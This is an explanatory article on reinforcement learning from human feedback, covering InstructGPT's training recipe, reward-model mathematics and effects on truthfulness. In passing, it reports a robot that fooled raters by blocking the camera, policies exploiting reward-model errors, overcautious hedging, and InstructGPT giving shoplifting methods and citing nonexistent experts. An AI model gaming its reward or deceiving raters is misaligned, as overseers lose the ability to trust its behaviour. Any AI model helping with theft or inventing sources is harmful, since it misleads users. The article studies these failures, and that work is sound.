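# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it trains chatbots, why their behaviour changes quickly, and what it does to factual accuracy

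## How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to give answers that people like. People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best. A second program learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then rewarded during training for answers that this program predicts people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version on simulated robots and video games in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it in a commercial product.

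RLHF comes late in training, after a much longer stage in which the model only learns to predict text. A developer can redo the later training without repeating that stage, which is one reason a chatbot's behaviour can change noticeably from one month to the next. RLHF trains the model to give answers that people prefer, and these are not always the true ones.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A thousand-word essay takes somewhat more than a thousand rounds.

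The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which followed GPT-2, has 175 billion of them. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model guesses the next token in real text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, repeating this across a huge body of writing. Traces of grammar rules and facts, such as the date of the moon landing, end up in the weights without anyone entering them, because they help the model guess. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, developers often can't match a single weight to a single trait, so changing weights can have unexpected effects.

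This stage produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 continued the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

This prediction is sensible, because a line like that on a web page could easily belong to a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Nothing in the prompt shows that it is a request to be answered. A user can supply the missing context, for example by typing the first line of a children's book about astronauts and letting the model continue. OpenAI's customers got useful work out of GPT-3 with carefully written prompts, but writing them took some skill.

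### Training it to answer

Fine-tuning means training the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of material. Post-training covers all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model responds. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to predict them token by token, just as it did with web pages. After enough examples, the model continues a request with an answer.

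Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate human examples does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

RLHF changes the training target from predicting text to producing answers people prefer. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and people pick the best. Their picks form the preference data, which is used to train a separate model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. Researchers call the language model the policy during the next stage, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring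 answers become more probable. The score is the only feedback the policy receives, and no one supplies a correct answer.

People are too slow to score all the practice answers directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had at most 60,000 human judgements per task, while their policy wrote 2 million practice answers. The reward model extends the judgements to the remaining answers, but it only estimates human preferences, and its estimates are reliable only for answers similar to those people saw. So Ziegler and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting model. Without this KL penalty, a policy that they rewarded for positive sentiment drifted into strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly".

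Commercial developers rarely publish how long each stage takes, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to a tested model with 32 billion weights, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The base model took about 47 of those days, and pretraining alone used 5.5 trillion tokens. Post-training took about nine days, including repeat runs to try different settings. It consisted of SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with rewards largely from automatic checks.

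The gap is much wider when measured by volume of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than 1% as many. The final Olmo 3 runs, across both sizes and all variants, took 1.49 million processor-hours, of which pretraining the larger model took about 1.05 million, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

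### Why people compare instead of scoring or writing

Ziegler and colleagues had raters score answers from 1 to 10 in an earlier version and ran into trouble, even though a score should carry more information than a simple choice between answers. Two good raters would often rank the answers in the same order but give them different scores. When scores clustered around 7 and 8, a lazy rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, because raters adjusted to the changing output of the model being trained. Comparisons avoid this drift because they don't use a scale.

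Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In separate tests with computer-generated judgements, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores for simulated robots, but neither was consistently better for Atari games. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find them easier. Training still turns the comparisons into a numerical score, much as a chess player's rating is calculated from wins and losses.

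Writing an ideal answer is harder still, and sometimes impossible. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people could demonstrate one by steering the joints of a one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers instead spent two hours writing a formula to describe a backflip. The resulting flip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from people comparing its attempts for under an hour.

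Comparing is easier, but raters still often disagree. When members of Ziegler's team each chose the best of four summaries, any two of them agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Pairs of hired raters agreed 46% of the time. One summary may be more accurate and another more readable, so the rater has to weigh accuracy against readability, and the choice doesn't record the reason for it. Raters can also pick a favourite without being able to tell whether its claims are true.

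### From backflips to summaries, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, researchers had already trained programs on human ratings, mostly in simple settings. Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to the large neural networks of the day. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The learning program never saw the game score or the official measure of success. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, though in the racing game Enduro it beat the same kind of program trained on the real score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, which made the method affordable.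 For an Atari game, the team estimated about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

OpenAI described one failure from that project in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters rewarded this because they were judging by what they could see. In this case, the researchers could fix the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

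In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls an early language prototype, from mid-2017, that didn't look promising enough to scale up. Ziegler and colleagues finished the first language project, training a GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They added the pretrained language model as a starting point and the penalty that kept it close to natural text. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 86 to 88% of the time.

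Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human comparisons, and the tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The copying kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported statements, against 6 of 30 for the untuned model on each. But they suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy, which may partly explain why the summaries raters preferred were also accurate.

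An accident in the same project shows how much the reward affects what a model learns. A coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

Stiennon and colleagues put most of their effort into data quality. They sent comparisons out in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. When choosing between two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). After training with 64,832 comparisons on Reddit posts, a model with 1.3 billion weights wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written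 ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. In the 6.7-billion-weight version, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons, trained a reward model, trained the policy and repeated the process. OpenAI then applied essentially the same procedure to general instructions in InstructGPT.

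Researchers disagree about how much the reinforcement learning part matters. Christiano, one of the sceptics, wrote in an early 2023 essay that imitation works nearly as well. In a footnote added long afterwards, he said that people overestimate RLHF's effect on a system's behaviour compared with the alternatives. A commenter under the essay objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely popular ChatGPT. They disagree about what would have happened if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on good example conversations alone, and nobody ran that experiment at the time.

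### Capability and behaviour

When asked to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 responded with more requests, even though its weights held plenty of information about the subject. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do when suitably prompted, and its behaviour, which is what it does by default. In their account, capabilities come from pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, while fine-tuning is cheap, is done regularly, and can bring out a capability or suppress it. OpenAI similarly described InstructGPT's training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining.

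That division of labour was a fair summary in 2023 but is now too simple. The research group Epoch AI attributes GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, to scaled-up post-training, so post-training can evidently add capability too. The distinction between ability and behaviour still holds, and a user can't tell from one bad answer whether a chatbot has lost an ability or just stopped using it.

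### What a developer can change

When a chatbot starts answering differently, at least five things could have happened. They run here roughly from slow to fast.

- The developer pretrained a new base model. This takes months for the largest models and doesn't happen often. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), that model, released in April, was the first since GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI had redone the base from scratch, and the company had put out several models between those two.
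- The developer ran new post-training on an existing base model. The nine days for Olmo 3 are a reasonable guide to the training itself, though collecting new preference data and testing the result can add to it.
- The developer connected new tools, such as web search. Building one takes time, but switching it on doesn't, and answers about this week's news change at once even if the weights stay the same.
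- The developer put a different model behind the same name. Companies keep fixed versions of their models, known as snapshots, and can redirect users from one to another whenever they like. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for customers who had been using GPT-3.
- The developer edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally don't see. This is only text, so a new version can go live the same day.

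Settings and bugs can also change a chatbot's behaviour quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its coding assistant to three causes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16, it added a system prompt line that capped the length of replies, which lowered the model's score on one test by 3%, and it removed the line four days later. None of the three changed the model's weights, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. To everyone else, Claude seemed to have got worse, and Anthropic's staff took more than a week to find the bug.

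## InstructGPT: the three-step recipe and its results

InstructGPT is a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Of the models with published methods, it is the most similar to the first ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in data collection. The announcement doesn't include dataset sizes or training settings, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published nearly all of these details for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

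The InstructGPT recipe has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with that model's scores as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the standard pipeline before covering later methods such as direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. The numbers below are for those research models. In January 2022, customers received slightly different versions, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback with a modified method.

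### The labellers and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To get the job, candidates had to spot sensitive text, rank answers much as the researchers did, and write careful replies to delicate prompts. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and that neither group represents people in general.

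Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI told them on that page that it could use their data for training. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and kept each user's prompts in one part of the data, so no test user's prompts were used for training. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, while 12% were open questions and 11% asked for brainstorming.

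GPT-3 didn't follow instructions, so customers rarely gave it any. OpenAI therefore had few instructions to train on at the start, so the labellers wrote the first ones themselves.

| Step | Training prompts | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

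The example answers were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts that labellers wrote and 39 for customers' prompts.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. The labellers also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes to flag problems such as made-up information, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

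Labellers who ranked the same answers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Labellers in a separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. To save money, OpenAI collected only a single labeller's judgement on most comparisons.

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a useful answer containing an error could rank above a more accurate but less useful one.

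### From rankings to a score

The reward model has to give each answer a number, but the data contain no numbers, only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s, connects the two. It gives every competitor a positive strength $s$ and assumes that competitor A beats competitor B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

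A competitor three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. To allow scores that can be any number, positive or negative, write each strength as $s = e^r$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. With a gap of 0 the model predicts a 50% preference, with a gap of 1 it predicts 73%, with 2 it predicts 88%, and with 3 it predicts 95%. (The 73% here has nothing to do with the labellers' 73% agreement. The two numbers happen to coincide.)

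Training looks for the reward model weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. That means multiplying the probabilities of all the choices together, and since a product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to work with, the program adds up their logarithms instead. Flipping the sign turns this into a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

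Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one ranked lower, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights. $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs it contains. $E$ is an average over the dataset.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. This gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, so the loss for that pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. A reward model that scores the two equally has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the labeller picks.

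Labellers can choose differently between the same two answers. If 73 out of 100 prefer answer A, a gap of 1 between the answers' scores gives an average loss of about 0.58. A gap of 3 gives a higher loss, 0.86, because each of the 27 who disagree adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the gap matches how often people choose A. The score therefore measures how widely people share a preference and hardly reflects how strongly they feel it. An answer that everyone finds very slightly better gets a bigger gap than one that two thirds of people find far better.

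The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves the gaps between them and the predictions unchanged. Before the next step, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

OpenAI first trained the reward model on all the pairs shuffled into one dataset. The model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of those particular answers and predicted new choices badly. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same answer up to eight times. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step solved this and took less computation.

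Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model, with 6 billion weights, for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-weight version was unstable in training and would have needed much more computing power to run. To check that the reward model hadn't just learned the tastes of individual labellers, they split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward model predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers it had learned from and 69.6% of choices by those it hadn't. Labellers agreed with each other not much more often than that, but the reward model's predictions were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

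### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a version of GPT-3 that has already learned from the example answers. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights, written $\phi$, to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

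The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for an answer $y$ that the policy wrote to the prompt $x$.

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. It compares the probability that the policy now gives to its answer, $\pi^{RL}$, with the probability under the starting model, $\pi^{SFT}$. If the two are the same, the logarithm of their ratio is zero and there is no penalty. Averaged over many answers, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, which is lenient. Making an answer ten times more probable lowers its reward by only 0.05 points. But the penalty adds up over long answers. Doubling the probability of every token in a 100-token answer lowers the reward by 1.4 points, which is more than the 1-point gap between two answers that corresponds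 to a 73% preference for the better one.

The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added the term to repair damage they found in early runs. They also trained models without it for comparison, but "InstructGPT" in their paper normally means the models trained with it.

To maximise the objective, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. One round goes like this:

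1. The program draws 512 prompts, and the policy writes an answer to each, choosing tokens according to its current probabilities.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer one score. The program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates from the unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. It starts as a copy of the reward model and learns alongside the policy.
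4. The program compares the reward that actually arrived with the estimate. Where the result was better than expected, it makes the chosen tokens more probable, and where it was worse, less probable. A high score can therefore still count against an answer if the value function predicted a higher one.
5. The program makes these changes in eight small steps of 64 answers each. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from where it stood when the policy wrote the answer, PPO gives no credit for moving it further in the same direction.

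The program then discards the 512 answers, and the updated policy writes new ones. The 20% limit keeps the policy's change in each round small, because the scores describe the policy that wrote those answers and become less relevant as it changes. The KL penalty instead limits the total distance from the starting model. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, and each prompt came up about eight times.

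Each answer gets a single score. If labellers tend to like a certain kind of answer, and one such answer contains a wrong date, the update can make the wrong date more probable along with the rest of the answer.

### How a small reward can reverse a default

Leaving out the pretraining term, it is possible to work out exactly which policy the objective favours. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it in a few lines. Take a single prompt, and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting probability of each answer. The objective is

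$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

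$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this in gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Under this ideal policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

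This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to get an updated belief. Here the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a clarifying question 10% of the time and otherwise answers straight away. The reward model scores the question 1 point higher than the answer, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the question. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of asking are multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148. They rise from 1:9 to 148:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 94%. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is only 2.7, and the probability rises to 23%.

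| $\beta$ | Probability after a reward advantage of 0.1 | After an advantage of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT) | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

The bottom row uses InstructGPT's setting, where an advantage of a tenth of a point is enough to turn a habit the model shows one time in ten into one it shows nearly always. In the Bradley–Terry model, that advantage corresponds to people choosing the answer 52.5% of the time. A slight preference among people who are almost evenly split could therefore, in principle, reverse the model's default.

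As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, the policy only approaches this ideal as training converges, and 500 rounds may stop well short of it. The paper also reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. For InstructGPT, however, the penalty did matter. Labellers' ratings were highest with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, and were poor at both 0 and 2. With no penalty, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation, while a very strong penalty leaves it barely able to learn.

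The formula also implies that an answer the starting model would never give stays at zero probability however good it is, because the reward multiplies the starting probability. In practice, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million is also unlikely to be reinforced, since PPO can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the policy will probably not write that answer even once in 256,000 attempts. This fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

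One InstructGPT answer probably shows the reward changing a default behaviour. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-weight model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before suggesting that the pumpkin might break. GPT-3 had claimed that pumpkins are strong magnets. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labellers, which told them to reward humility about the limits of one's knowledge. The labellers may have favoured cautious answers slightly too often, leading the policy to hedge even on a question with an obvious answer.

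### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the output of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion weights, labellers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time.

GPT-3 on its own is a weak baseline, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with a prefix showing how to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and they used the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. The prefix improved GPT-3's results, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

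GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because most test prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models and had phrased their requests to suit them. The team repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. That makes it unlikely that InstructGPT won just because the people judging it had also produced its training data, although OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two companies.

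The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative about RLHF itself, since both models had learned from people. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-weight model that had only imitated example answers. This is evidence against the view that imitation works nearly as well, at least for these data. It doesn't settle the question, because the imitation model had about 13,000 mostly short examples, and nobody tested how it would have done with as much labelling effort as went into the rankings.

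Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. They used about a million examples from each, far more than InstructGPT's 13,000 example answers. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. The academic collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

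InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 replied with more writing assignments in French. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English but kept calling the frog by its Swedish name. It could also answer questions about computer code, another small part of the training data.

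InstructGPT followed harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, it offered several methods, whereas GPT-3 only listed more questions of the same sort. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to prioritising helpfulness in training. The toxicity of InstructGPT's output also depended on its instructions. It produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but had no advantage without that request and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

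InstructGPT also handled false premises poorly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts think the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, but that there was no hard scientific evidence for this. The answer was fluent and balanced, but it cited experts who do not exist. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the training set probably contained too few prompts with false premises.

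### The cost in computing and in test scores

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in one day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. These figures leave out the reward model and the labellers' wages, but Ouyang and colleagues say the whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3's training did. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a bigger model.

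That proportion belongs to its time: post-training took up a much larger share of the work on Olmo 3 in 2025.

In early InstructGPT runs, reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on several public tests of language ability, a side effect that researchers call an alignment tax. The pretraining term in the objective countered this effect. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tests.

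| Test | GPT-3 | After RL without pretraining text | After RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, often with numbers) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When the prompt included worked examples, adding pretraining text during training recovered nearly all of the lost performance on SQuAD and more than all of it on HellaSwag. Without examples, the recovery was less consistent. On DROP in this setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the policy trained without pretraining text scored 13.1, and adding the text raised that only to 15.2. The model that had only imitated example answers scored 15.8 on the same test, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole drop.

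Some of the loss may reflect a change in behaviour more than in ability. SQuAD and DROP measure how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, such as "25 to 44". A model that has learned to reply in complete sentences loses points for the extra words even when it is right. Scores recover considerably when the prompt includes worked examples, which show the model what format to use.

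Ouyang and colleagues tried to preserve the smallest model's old abilities with a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell a lot. Mixing in pretraining text worked better because it gives the policy direct practice at what it would otherwise lose. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every practice answer, which doubled the training time.

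### Did it make the models more truthful?

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. In the first, labellers checked answers to tasks that should use only information from a supplied text, such as summarising an article. GPT-3 included information that wasn't in the text 41% of the time, and InstructGPT did so 21% of the time.

The other measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer gets full credit if it is both true and informative, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The early version of the paper reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often", probably because two of TruthfulQA's creators, mentioned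 in the acknowledgements, had pointed out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human judges found small but statistically significant improvements, except in the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

So compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT was more truthful on both measures. Yet some readers of the same results have concluded that RLHF made hallucination worse. They are right too, because they are making a different comparison. OpenAI published these averages across the three model sizes:

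| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

(The 17.2% for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but the order of the three models is the same with either number.)

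On tasks with a supplied text, training GPT-3 to imitate people's answers cut invented content by about four fifths. The model that also went through reinforcement learning invented content more than twice as often as the one that only imitated, though still far less often than GPT-3. Saying that "RLHF halved hallucination" wrongly credits reinforcement learning with the improvement, because imitation alone had reduced hallucination by more than half.

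Length probably explains some of the difference. The imitation model learned from short examples, and labellers marked an answer if it contained any invented content, so a shorter answer was less likely to be marked. If, for illustration, each sentence had a 4% chance of containing invented content, 8% of two-sentence answers would be marked, and 18% of five-sentence answers. That is roughly the gap in the table, with no change in accuracy per sentence. There is other evidence that the imitation model's answers contained little information. On one version of TruthfulQA, automatic scoring rated 52% of the largest imitation model's answers as true, but only 27% as both true and informative. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71% and 69%.

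The table also doesn't show a single model before and after reinforcement learning. The imitation model in the table had gone through the example answers 16 times, while reinforcement learning started from a different model that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the extra invention may therefore have been there before reinforcement learning began.

Even so, labellers in the final evaluations preferred InstructGPT to the imitation model by nearly three to one, though they were told to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Fewer than one in five of InstructGPT's answers to the supplied-text tasks contained anything invented, and those tasks were a minority of the prompts. So on most prompts, labellers could prefer an answer for being fuller or more useful without having to overlook a false statement.

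OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which had the same weaknesses. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data and ran the ranking and reinforcement learning steps several times. When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

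OpenAI also explained in the announcement why plausible but wrong answers were hard to eliminate. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Example answers could mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example reflects what its human writer knows. A trainer who writes down an obscure date from their own knowledge teaches the model to state such dates confidently, including those it never learned. OpenAI wrote that there was "currently no source of truth" to check answers against during reinforcement learning.

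## Weekly retraining at Anthropic and repeated rounds at Meta

OpenAI ran the ranking and reinforcement learning steps several times for ChatGPT, and a developer can keep repeating them as long as the raters keep working. Raters compare answers from the newest model. The developer trains a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, then uses it to train a new policy, which the raters see next. Each round produces a chatbot that behaves a little differently from the last.

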